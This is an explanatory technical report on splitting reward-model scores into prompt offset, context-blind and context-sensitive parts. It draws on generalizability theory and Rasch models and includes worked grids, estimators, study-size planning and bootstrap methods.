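# Measuring how much of a reward model's judgment ignores the prompt: variance components and many-facet Rasch models

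## Reward models and the parts of a score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a user's request, called the prompt x, and a response y, and returns a score r(x, y) for how good the response is. Companies that build large language models train reward models on judgments made by people or other AI systems, then use the scores in place of new judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect.

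A response can get a high score because it answers the prompt well, or because it is long, fluent and polite, in which case it might have scored just as well as an answer to a different prompt. Educational testing has had a similar problem for decades. An essay's mark depends on the writer, the topic and the marker, and researchers have developed ways to estimate how much each contributes. Two of these methods, generalizability theory and the many-facet Rasch model, could also be used to estimate how much of a reward model's score depends on the prompt.

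### What reward models are for

The most common kind of reward model outputs only a number. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, calls training such a model the most widely adopted way to get a learning signal. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists generative reward models, which write a critique of the response, and systems with no reward model, which use fixed rules to check things like whether an answer is correct.

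The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning. A language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B for this step. The recipe takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and adds a penalty for length to the reward model's scores.

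A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several responses to one prompt, and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Or the developer can score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that this filtering depends on how scores compare between prompts, whereas best-of-n only needs the responses to one prompt in the right order.

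### The Bradley–Terry rule

Most training data for reward models consists of comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume a rule that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(y1 beats y2 given x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one.

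The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons can determine only score differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Rufus-Air*'s analysis of HH-RLHF, for instance, the winning responses average −4.23 and the losing ones −8.41. Only the difference of 4.18 matters, so the minus signs don't indicate disapproval. For a single pair with that difference, the formula gives the winner about a 98 percent chance of being preferred.

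Liu and colleagues describe how reward models are usually built. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small new layer that converts the network's internal representation of the text into one number. The network processes the prompt and response together as one sequence, so the prompt is always available to it, but nothing in the training objective forces the network to use it.

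### Why training can succeed without the prompt

If a reward model ignored the prompt completely, its score would be some function b(y) of the response alone, and its training loss would be −log σ(b(y_w) − b(y_l)). Such a model could fit its training data unless the data contained contradictory preferences between texts, for example if the same two responses appeared under two prompts and a different one won each time.

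That rarely happens because, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, the space of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset, so each training example typically has its own pair of texts. The loss falls as long as the gap within each pair grows, whatever the source of the gap. In classical uses of the Bradley–Terry rule, such as rating players in a chess league, a fixed set of players meet repeatedly, and each result constrains the ratings of both. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, notes that the items compared in reward modeling are typically unique combinations of prompt and response.

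In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether the system knows who the South African president is. One language model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another replies that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The user prefers the second reply. A reward model could learn from this pair that Ramaphosa is the right answer to that question, or it could equally learn that a full sentence with a caveat beats a bare name. Either lesson widens the gap between the two scores and lowers the loss.

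The second lesson is also hard to detect with ordinary tests. If annotators tend to like complete, careful-sounding answers whatever the question, a model that has learned only this preference will also do well on new comparisons from the same kind of data. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model uses the prompt.

Training leaves open whether a reward model ignores the prompt. It may not, because a pretrained language model already represents a good deal about whether an answer fits a question, and some human choices are impossible to predict without that information. But the worry has some empirical support, since Mao and colleagues found a released reward model whose score gaps stayed centered near their original values when they substituted other prompts.

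### Three parts, not two

To ask how much the prompt matters, one needs to split the score. Take some collection of prompts and some collection of responses, and imagine scoring every response under every prompt. Each score is then a sum:

r(x, y) = μ + a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

The constant μ is the average of all the scores. The *prompt offset* a(x) is the average score under prompt x minus μ. For example, a reward model might score every answer to an obscure tax question lower than every answer to a request for a birthday greeting.

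The *context-blind part* b(y) is the average score of response y over all the prompts, minus μ. For example, a tidy, courteous paragraph may score higher than a curt fragment under both the tax question and the birthday request.

The *context-sensitive part* c(x, y) is the remainder, which is specific to the combination of prompt x and response y. For example, "Cyril Ramaphosa" is a good answer to the question about South Africa but a bad answer to the same question about France.

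All of these quantities depend on the collections. Averages over prompts about politics will differ from averages over prompts about cooking, so a response's context-blind part is defined only relative to a range of prompts. A context-blind part is not in itself a defect, since a reward model should give gibberish a low score under nearly every prompt.

Now compare two responses to the same prompt:

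r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = [b(y1) − b(y2)] + [c(x, y1) − c(x, y2)]

The average μ and the prompt offset no longer appear. This is why dividing a score into only two parts, one that depends on the prompt and one that does not, is risky. The prompt offset depends entirely on the prompt but never helps to choose between responses.

If c is zero everywhere, a reward model puts any two responses in the same order under every prompt. Moving a response from one prompt to another could still change its score by a large amount. Anyone who measured the use of the prompt by how far scores move would therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses the prompt to compare responses.

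Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts, one prompt-free and one prompt-related. This works for their purposes because they study gaps between responses, where the offset a(x) cancels. A two-way split would combine a(x) and c(x, y) if applied to raw scores.

Whether the offset matters depends on how the scores are used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves every comparison within a prompt, every best-of-n choice and the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. But the offset can change which responses a developer keeps when filtering across prompts. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 1 and 2, and two responses to another prompt score 5 and 6. A developer who keeps the best half of the pool keeps both responses to the second prompt. If the scores under the first prompt were 10 points higher, the developer would keep both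 responses to the first instead. In reinforcement learning, the offset does not change which behavior earns the highest expected reward, because the language model chooses its responses but not its prompts.

### Two traditions of measurement

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory; their first article on it appeared in 1963, according to Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory*. The theory concerns how well a few observations represent the average over all acceptable conditions. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* calls a set of similar conditions, such as the possible essay topics or the possible raters, a *facet*. In Brennan's invented writing test, every person writes on every topic and every rater marks every essay. The scores have a variance of 0.64. Of this, 0.25 comes from differences between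 persons, 0.06 from differences in difficulty between topics, and 0.15 from the interaction of the two, meaning that the ranking of the writers changes with the topic. Each such portion is a *variance component*. If responses replace persons and user prompts replace topics, the three figures correspond to the variances of b, a and c. The analogy is imperfect because Brennan's writers produce a new essay for each topic, while a response remains the same text when someone rescores it under a second prompt.

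The other tradition starts with the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who in 1960 modeled a person's success on a test item by subtracting the item's difficulty from the person's ability. The difference is the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. John Michael Linacre's many-facet version of 1989, which he outlines in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, also subtracts the rater's severity. Persons, items and raters then share a single scale, so we can compare their spreads directly. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes does this for 18 raters of a German-language writing test. Even after the raters had trained extensively, their severities covered 4.64 log-odds units, nearly a third of the 14.93 units between the strongest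 and weakest examinees. Eckes uses "facet" more broadly than Brennan, for anything that systematically affects the scores, including examinees. This broader sense suits reward models, where an experimenter can vary the response as well as the prompt.

Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry rule already use the log-odds scale of Rasch models. The gap between two scores is a log-odds because the sigmoid function is the inverse of the log-odds transformation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, combines the Rasch model with generalizability theory. It adds a term for the interaction of person and item, then divides up the variance on the log-odds scale as generalizability theory does with raw scores. The basic Rasch model only adds and subtracts separate effects, so it has no term for c(x, y).

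### Two meanings of "prompt"

In essay testing, a prompt is the topic that the writer has to address, which is close to a user's request. In work on language models as raters, the word often means something else. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies generalizability theory to simulated scores that three language models give to 120 short texts by learners of English. The four levels of the "prompt" facet are four wordings of the scoring rubric. The interaction of response and prompt makes up only 3.2 percent of the variance. A small interaction is desirable here because it means that the raters rank the learners in much the same order however the rubric is worded. The learners all had the same task, asking a professor for more time, so neither this figure nor the rest of the data can show how much the scores depend on the request.

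In this report, *prompt* means the user's request, and *rating instruction* means the text that tells a judge how to score. Other work uses *prompt* differently. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a paper on whether language models' judgments match the outcomes people intend, has a prompt facet whose levels are styles of instruction to the model, such as a plain one and one that elicits step-by-step reasoning. In the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, "prompt sensitivity" refers to the format of a test question, such as multiple choice or open-ended.

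If two responses to one prompt were scored under any other prompt, the difference between the context-blind parts of their scores would stay the same, but the difference between the context-sensitive parts could shrink, grow or change sign. What fraction of the score differences that decide rankings would remain if the prompt changed?

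## Estimating the parts from a grid of prompts and responses

Suppose a reward model scores two replies to the question about South Africa's president. The careful reply that names Cyril Ramaphosa gets 6, and the bare "Jacob Zuma" gets 2. These two scores can't show how much of the 4-point gap depends on the prompt. If the gap is entirely context-blind, the careful reply would also score 4 points higher as an answer to a request for a pancake recipe. If it is entirely context-sensitive, the two replies would have the same average score across all prompts.

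### What scores under the original prompt cannot show

In most collections of reward-model scores, each response has a score only under its *original prompt*, the one it was written for. Statisticians call this a *nested* design, because each response belongs to a single prompt. In a *crossed* design, every response has a score under every prompt.

Write V(b) for the variance of the context-blind part and V(c) for the variance of the context-sensitive part. In a nested design, the responses to one prompt differ by

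V(responses within a prompt) = V(b) + V(c)

and the data reveal only the sum. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the same rule for tests. If each person answers different items, the variance due to items and the variance due to the interaction of persons and items merge into one figure.

Collecting more nested data doesn't help separate b(y) from c(x, y), because moving any amount from one to the other leaves every score in the dataset unchanged. Only scores from the grid's empty cells would reveal the difference. A statistical model can still produce two separate numbers, but only by assuming something about those cells. For example, an analyst who finds that longer responses score higher might attribute that variance to the context-blind part. This assumes that a long response would keep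 its advantage under a different prompt, which can't be checked with nested data.

Brennan's writing test illustrates this merging. In the crossed version, the interaction of persons and raters has a variance of 0.04, and the residual, which includes the three-way interaction with topics, has a variance of 0.12. If a different set of raters marks each topic, the two merge into a single component of 0.16, which an analyst cannot separate without the crossed data.

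Rescoring every response under one substitute, such as an empty prompt or a single generic instruction, does not isolate the context-blind part either. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls this "the problem of one". When a study includes only one condition of a facet, the effects of at least two facets are confounded. A response's score under the generic instruction combines its context-blind part with any effect specific to that response under that instruction.

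### Rescoring under donor prompts

The solution is to score each response under several *donor prompts*, meaning prompts it was not written for. This is easy with a reward model, which accepts any pairing of prompt and response.

The statistician Art Owen has worked out the theory for functions that a computer can evaluate wherever one likes. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, considers pairs of evaluations that share some inputs and draw the others afresh. For a reward model, this means scoring the same response under two prompts, x and x′, drawn independently of each other and of the response. The scores then have the response in common and nothing else, so their covariance is the context-blind variance:

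Cov(r(x, y), r(x′, y)) = V(b)

The context-sensitive parts do not contribute because they average to zero over prompts for any given response. Half the average squared difference between the two scores is V(a) + V(c). Because this sum includes V(a), the variance of the prompt offset, it does not isolate the interaction on its own.

If every response has a score under every prompt, the usual method is a two-way analysis of variance. Let there be n_x prompts and n_y responses. The calculation uses the average score of each response, the average score under each prompt and the overall average, and forms three *mean squares*:

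- MS_response = n_x × Σ(response average − overall average)² / (n_y − 1)
- MS_prompt = n_y × Σ(prompt average − overall average)² / (n_x − 1)
- MS_interaction = Σ(score − response average − prompt average + overall average)² / ((n_x − 1)(n_y − 1))

The first sum runs over responses, the next over prompts and the last over all cells. If the prompts and responses are random samples from larger collections, the expected value of MS_interaction is V(c), and the expected value of MS_response is V(c) + n_x V(b). Solving for the variances gives the *random-effects estimators*:

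- V(b) ≈ (MS_response − MS_interaction) / n_x
- V(a) ≈ (MS_prompt − MS_interaction) / n_y
- V(c) ≈ MS_interaction

In most testing applications, MS_interaction also contains random noise, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that only repeated trials in the same cell can separate that noise from the interaction. Reward models that output a number have very little of this noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reran three of them on another type of GPU with higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more.

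Language-model judges that sample their answers vary from run to run, so a study of them needs several runs per cell, each generating a new answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, found that 99.8 percent of the repeats had at first returned a stored copy of an earlier answer, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### A grid of two prompts and two responses

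Two hypothetical reward models each score four prompt-response pairs. The pairs combine two prompts, which ask for the same explanation "for a child" and "for a specialist", with two responses, one simple and one technical.

| Prompt | Model one: simple | Model one: technical | Model two: simple | Model two: technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a child | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| For a specialist | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

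Model one scores the simple response higher for the child and the technical one higher for the specialist. Its overall average is 6, and so is its average under each prompt, so there is no prompt offset. The simple response averages 6.5 and the technical one 5.5, so their context-blind parts are +0.5 and −0.5, with a mean square of 0.25. The remainder in each cell is +1.5 or −1.5. For example, the simple response scores 8 for the child, 1.5 above its average. The mean squared interaction is therefore 2.25, and the context-blind part is 10 percent of the total of 2.5.

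Model two scores the simple response 3 points higher than the other for both prompts. The simple response averages 7.5 and the other 4.5, so their context-blind parts are +1.5 and −1.5, with a mean square of 2.25. The child prompt averages 6.5 and the specialist prompt 5.5, so the prompt offsets are +0.5 and −0.5, with a mean square of 0.25. Adding these parts to the overall average reproduces every score exactly, so the interaction is zero. When the offset is excluded, 100 percent of the variance is context-blind.

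Both models' scores have a total variance of 2.5, and both models give the simple response an 8 on the child prompt. Someone who saw only the scores for that prompt would conclude that both models score simple explanations higher.

### Why a variance estimate can be negative

These percentages describe the four cells and nothing beyond them. If the two prompts are a sample from some larger collection, the random-effects estimators apply, and for Model one they give a strange result. MS_response is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 1 = 1, and MS_interaction is 4 × 2.25 / 1 = 9. The estimate of the context-blind variance is then

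(1 − 9) / 2 = −4

The estimate can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because it is a difference between two noisy quantities. A response's average over two prompts contains its context-blind part plus the average of two interaction effects, which don't cancel in so small a sample. If V(c) is 9, the interaction effects alone should give the response averages a variance of about 9/2 = 4.5. The actual averages, 6.5 and 5.5, have a variance of only 0.5. Subtracting the expected interaction variance from the observed variance gives 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.

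The estimate of −4 therefore gives no sign of a context-blind part, but the grid is far too small to find one. If the true variance is zero, an unbiased estimator's results must average zero, which is possible only if some of them are negative. Owen notes that sums of squares avoid negative estimates, but also shows that no unbiased sum of squares exists for a covariance like the one that gives V(b).

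The simple percentages have the opposite fault. Even if a reward model has no context-blind part, the mean squared response effect in a grid with n prompts will make up roughly 1/n of the combined variance of the response and interaction effects, because the interactions don't fully cancel in the averages. That is about half with two prompts, 10 percent with ten and 2 percent with fifty. Model one's 10 percent is well below the half that a completely context-sensitive model would show on average in a two-prompt grid, which is why the other estimate was negative.

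A developer who cares only about these two prompts can treat them as *fixed* and use the mean squared effects, but one who wants to know about prompts in general has to treat them as *random*. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three topics and two raters, this choice changes the reliability from 0.74, if the topics stand for a larger set, to 0.88, if they are the only topics of interest.

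Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, according to the NCME slides, and some software does so automatically. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), part of a package for evaluating AI systems, sets them to zero before returning the results. This is harmless for a single report, but if someone averages estimates of V(b) across twenty reward models, the average will be too high unless the negative values are kept. A larger grid is a better remedy because it makes large negative estimates rare.

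### Responses that belong to the prompts in the grid

In practice, the responses in a grid are usually related. A typical study takes a set of prompts, collects two or more responses to each, and scores every response under several of the prompts. The plain two-way analysis ignores who wrote each response and for which prompt, so it can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a1 and a2 are responses to prompt A, and b1 and b2 are responses to prompt B. A reward model gives these scores:

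| Scoring prompt | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The average under each prompt is 5. The four responses average 6, 4, 6 and 4, so their context-blind parts are +1 or −1, with a mean square of 1. The interaction is +3 when a response is paired with its original prompt and −3 otherwise, with a mean square of 9. In the plain analysis, 90 percent of the variance therefore counts as context-sensitive.

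Yet under both prompts, a1 scores 2 points higher than a2, and b1 scores 2 points higher than b2. This reward model's preference between two responses written for the same prompt therefore doesn't depend on which prompt it is given. It scores a1 and a2 lower under prompt B, where they are off topic, but both drop by the same 6 points.

The random-effects estimator does no better. MS_response is 2.67 and MS_interaction is 24, so it estimates the context-blind variance as (2.67 − 24) / 2 = −10.67. This error comes from a violated assumption, not from chance in a small sample. The estimator assumes that the interaction effects of different responses are independent, but those of a1 and a2 are identical. A larger grid would reduce the error but not remove it. With 50 prompts, two responses to each and the same 6-point gain, the gain would still add about 0.7 to the estimated interaction variance.

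Splitting the interaction in two fixes this. The derivation below was done for this report and doesn't come from a study of reward models, but the underlying design is standard. In the NCME slides' example, a team of raters all assessed the same teachers, on tasks unique to each teacher. Here, original prompts replace teachers, responses replace tasks, and scoring prompts replace raters.

Let p be the original prompt of response y. The context-blind part splits into g(p), the average for all responses written for p, and h(y), the amount by which y differs from that average. The context-sensitive part splits in the same way, into m(x, p), which all responses written for p share when scored under x, and k(x, y), which is specific to the response:

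r(x, y) = μ + a(x) + g(p) + h(y) + m(x, p) + k(x, y)

The *match effect* is how much higher m is when the scoring prompt is the original prompt than when it is a donor. In the grid above it is 6 points. The *ranking interaction*, k(x, y), is the only context-sensitive term that can change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

Now take two responses to the same original prompt and write D(x) for the difference between their scores under scoring prompt x. Everything the two responses share drops out:

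D(x) = [h(y1) − h(y2)] + [k(x, y1) − k(x, y2)]

The first bracket is the same under every scoring prompt. Two scoring prompts, x and x′, are therefore enough to estimate both variances:

- V(h) ≈ the average of D(x) × D(x′) / 2
- V(k) ≈ the average of (D(x) − D(x′))² / 4

The averages run over pairs of responses and, if there are more than two scoring prompts, over all pairs of different scoring prompts. The *context-blind share* is

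V(h) / (V(h) + V(k))

In the grid, D is 2 under both prompts for both the a responses and the b responses. That gives V(h) = 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 and V(k) = 0, so the context-blind share is 100 percent.

Changing four of the scores shows that the plain analysis has little to do with the context-blind share. If a1 and a2 swap scores under prompt B, and b1 and b2 swap scores under prompt A, then a1 beats a2 under prompt A but loses to it under prompt B, and b1 beats b2 under prompt B but loses to it under prompt A. The context-sensitive figure from the plain analysis rises only from 90 to 100 percent. But D is now 2 under one prompt and −2 under the other, so V(h) is −2, V(k) is 4, and the context-blind share, with the negative estimate set to zero, falls from 100 percent to 0.

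A study that reports only how much scores fall under wrong prompts measures the match effect but provides no estimate of the share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collected suitable data by rescoring each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases. For the wrong prompts, they list two statistics, the fraction of variance between prompts and the average fall in score. Finding the ranking interaction would take a further calculation on the same scores.

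If the donors are a separate set of prompts, their average offset may differ from that of the original prompts, and the fall in score used to estimate the average match effect will include that difference. Rotating the prompts, so that each serves as a donor equally often for responses to the others, makes the offsets cancel. The context-blind share doesn't need this precaution, because offsets never enter D.

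### What a given share means

A share of 70 percent has a direct interpretation. If one response beats another by 2 points under one prompt, the expected gap under another randomly chosen prompt is 1.4 points, assuming that the gaps follow a normal distribution. Under the same assumption, the chance that the two responses stay in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(share) / π

If the context-blind share is zero, a pair of responses has a 50 percent chance of keeping its order when the prompt changes. The chance rises to 67 percent for a share of 50 percent, 80 percent for a share of 80 percent, and 90 percent for a share of 95 percent. So even a reward model with a share of 80 percent reverses about one pair in five.

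The share depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction. Suppose that, for every pair of responses, a reward model prefers the same response under both prompts, but by 4 points under the original prompt and by 1 point under a donor. Then V(h) is 4 × 1 / 2 = 2 and V(k) is (4 − 1)² / 4 = 2.25, so the context-blind share is 47 percent, although no ranking changes. This could easily happen with real models, since two good answers to the wrong question may both score near the bottom of the range. The share is therefore worth reporting alongside the proportion of pairs that change order and a comparison of the typical size of D under original prompts and under donors.

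The share also depends on which responses are in the study. Adding gibberish to the pool would raise V(h), because a competent reward model gives gibberish low scores under any prompt. Anand found a strong effect of this sort with language models as judges. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten leading systems of similar quality, differences between systems fell to between 1.9 and 4.2 percent of the variance on three of the four sets of test questions. A context-blind share measured on responses from one strong language model may therefore differ considerably from one measured on a mixture of strong and weak models.

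Finally, the investigator has to decide what counts as another prompt. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write that there is no universally correct definition of a replication, and that an estimate is useful only if the data match the replications the investigator has in mind. Paraphrases of the original prompt will produce a high context-blind share in any sensible reward model, because the right ranking shouldn't change. Unrelated prompts are a much more demanding test, and it is debatable whether they are a fair sample of any inputs the model will receive in use.

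### Planning the study

Generalizability theory separates the study that estimates the variance components from the *decision study*, which uses them to predict how well another design would work. To make this prediction, researchers divide each component by the number of conditions that the new design averages over. In Brennan's writing test, averaging over three topics cuts the variance of the interaction between persons and topics from 0.15 to 0.05.

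The same rule tells a developer how many scoring prompts it takes to measure the context-blind part of individual responses, for example in order to subtract it from their scores. If each response's score is an average over n prompts, the reliability of the differences between responses to the same original prompt is

V(h) / (V(h) + V(k)/n)

For n = 1, the formula gives the context-blind share. If that share is 50 percent, four prompts give a reliability of 80 percent and nine give 90 percent. A test designer would call this reliability the generalizability coefficient and want it as high as possible, because a student's result shouldn't depend on the choice of questions. For a reward model, a high value may mean that the model is neglecting the prompt.

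Averaging over more prompts does not reduce error from sources of variation that the study holds constant. Anand shows this with about 350,000 judgments by nine language-model judges. When there is only one judge, its preferences for particular systems put a ceiling on the reliability of a comparison between systems, and adding test questions cannot raise that ceiling. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 for the full panel of judges and 0.80 for the six most current ones. Similarly, a grid scored by one reward model can establish the context-blind share of that model, but a claim about reward models in general requires a sample of them.

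To estimate the share itself, adding original prompts is usually better than adding scoring prompts. The table compares four ways to allocate 4,000 scorings, with two responses to each original prompt. The margins are approximate 95 percent margins for a true share of 50 percent, calculated assuming that all effects are normally distributed and that each original prompt gets its own random set of scoring prompts.

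| Original prompts | Scoring prompts per response | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | ±5 |
| 400 | 5 | ±5 |
| 100 | 20 | ±7 |
| 40 | 50 | ±11 |

This is because V(h) describes differences between responses, and 40 pairs of responses provide only 40 such differences, however often one rescores them. Anand faced the same limit when estimating the variance between systems from 42 systems, and the bootstrap interval was wider than the estimate itself. The smallest detectable difference between two systems doesn't involve that variance, and its interval was about ±7 percent.

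A complete grid is wasteful. With 1,000 prompts and two responses to each, scoring every response under every prompt takes 2 million scorings, while scoring each response under its original prompt and five others chosen at random takes 12,000.

### Bootstrapping over prompts

The margins in the table assume normal distributions, but real scores may be skewed or pile up at the ends of the range. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by drawing many new datasets from the original at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each one to see how much it varies.

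A bootstrap that resamples individual scores treats them as independent, but scores under the same prompt share an offset, and scores of the same response share a context-blind part. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculates the resulting error for a simple average. Take a full grid of 100 prompts and 200 responses in which prompts, responses and interactions each have a variance of 1. By Owen's formulas, resampling individual scores makes the estimated variance of the overall average about 100 times too small, so the margin of error is about 10 times too narrow.

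Owen's alternative resamples rows and columns independently and keeps the cells where they cross. In the example, this overestimates the variance by about 2 percent. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data, even for an average. Owen's method also works for grids with many empty cells. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends it to more than two facets by giving every level of every facet a random weight and weighting each cell by the product of its levels' weights.

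Tong and Brennan note in a University of Iowa research report that bootstrap estimates of variance components are biased. With scoring prompts, the bias arises because the same prompt can appear twice in a resampled dataset. D is identical under both copies, so the calculation counts this as a preference that stayed the same across different prompts. With five scoring prompts and a true context-blind share of 50 percent, the bootstrap datasets would show a share of about 60 percent.

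Tong and Brennan propose corrections. In another report in the same series, Brennan alone gives procedures for any balanced design whose facets are all random. A University of Iowa dissertation, *Estimating standard errors of estimated variance components in generalizability theory*, tested Tong and Brennan's rules on simulated data. With some exceptions, the rules gave adequate standard errors for normal data and for ratings with several categories, but results for yes-or-no data were more mixed.

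A simpler method works when each original prompt has its own random donors. The analyst can draw whole original prompts, each with all its responses and their scores, and recalculate the context-blind share for every draw. This avoids duplicating a scoring prompt within a comparison, and the variation between draws reflects the choice of both donors and responses. If all responses share the same few donors, the method treats those donors as fixed, so its margins of error will be too narrow for claims about other prompts.

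## The prompt offset: what item difficulty becomes in a reward model

A difficult test question lowers everyone's marks. The closest equivalent in a reward model is the prompt offset a(x), which all responses to a prompt share. The sign is reversed, so a "difficult" prompt has a low offset.

If all students answer the same questions, difficulty doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect how many of them reach a fixed pass mark. In generalizability theory, ranking students is a *relative* decision and comparing each student with a fixed mark is an *absolute* one. With a reward model, picking the best of several responses to one prompt is a relative decision, while keeping every response that scores above 5, whatever its prompt, is an absolute one.

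The analogy with item difficulty does not extend to the data. If the same class gets 90 percent on one question and 40 percent on another, the second question is harder. Annotators who compare responses only within a prompt provide no such link between prompts, just as teachers who rank only their own students don't show which class is stronger.

### Why pairwise training leaves the offset open

Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

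r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

The Bradley–Terry loss, pairwise accuracy and the best-of-n choice depend only on such differences, so the offset does not affect them. Two reward models with very different offsets can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well.

Training on ratings is different. Suppose people have rated n responses to one prompt, and let e be the error for each response, its score minus its rating. The average squared error splits into two terms:

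average of e² = average of (e − mean error)² + (mean score − mean rating)²

Adding c(x) changes the second term but not the first. The second term is smallest when the mean score equals the mean rating. If two responses score 5 and 3 but are rated 4 and 2, lowering both scores by 1 reduces the regression loss to zero and does not change the Bradley–Terry loss.

This freedom causes trouble when developers combine reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum or median of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own offsets. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 1 and 3. The minimums are 1 and 0, so the first response wins. If we add 10 to both of the first model's scores, its preference doesn't change, but the minimums become 1 and 3, so the second response wins. Eisenstein and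 colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls each pair's average toward zero and so determines the offset.

### Which uses depend on the offset

The table shows what happens when all scores under one prompt rise by the same amount. Most of its rows follow a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

| Use of the scores | Effect of the shift |
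|---|---|
| Comparing responses to one prompt, including best-of-n | None |
| Comparing two language models on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Comparing two language models on different prompts | Can change the result |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Can change what passes |
| Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool with many prompts | Can change what stays |
| Taking the minimum over several reward models | Can change the winner |

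A fixed threshold can keep a different share of responses when the data change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The same threshold kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half. In the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46 to 60 percent for five of six reward models. Shifts in the offset and real differences between the responses could both contribute to this.

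Differences between prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Landesberg attributes the gap mainly to differences in baseline between prompts, though the judge's coarse scores, which tied in 67 percent of comparisons, probably contributed too.

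### Why responses to one prompt get similar scores

The *between-prompt variance share* is the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated it for six reward models on 519 HelpSteer2 prompts with two responses each. The shares ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. For human ratings of the same responses, the share was −0.01, which is zero apart from sampling error.

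These figures do not by themselves show that reward models rely heavily on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by replacing every prompt with one generic instruction, along the lines of "Please respond," so that the offset could no longer differ between responses. The shares were still between 0.44 and 0.59. For one model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

The terms from the previous section explain how this is possible. Call the average score of all the responses written for prompt p, when scored under p, the *prompt mean*. It equals

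μ + a(p) + g(p) + m(p, p)

where g(p) is the average context-blind part of those responses and m(p, p) is the interaction they share under their original prompt. Under a generic instruction z, the average becomes μ + a(z) + g(p) + m(z, p). The offset a(z) is now the same for everyone, but g(p) still varies, because responses to one prompt resemble each other. Requests for code produce code, and requests for a haiku produce very short texts.

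Between-prompt variance does not measure how much a reward model uses the prompt. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and simply gives longer texts higher scores. It gives two haiku written for one prompt scores of 1 and 2, and two essays written for another prompt scores of 8 and 9. The estimated between-prompt share is 0.98, although the prompt plays no part in the scores. In the earlier example with explanations for a child and a specialist, Model one had no between-prompt variance, although its ranking reversed with the prompt.

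Adjusting the real models' scores for response length lowered the six shares by at most 0.05, so length explains only a small part of them. Topic, format and style may explain some of the rest, but four statistical models that used text features and a numerical summary of each response's meaning left shares of 0.26 to 0.55 unexplained.

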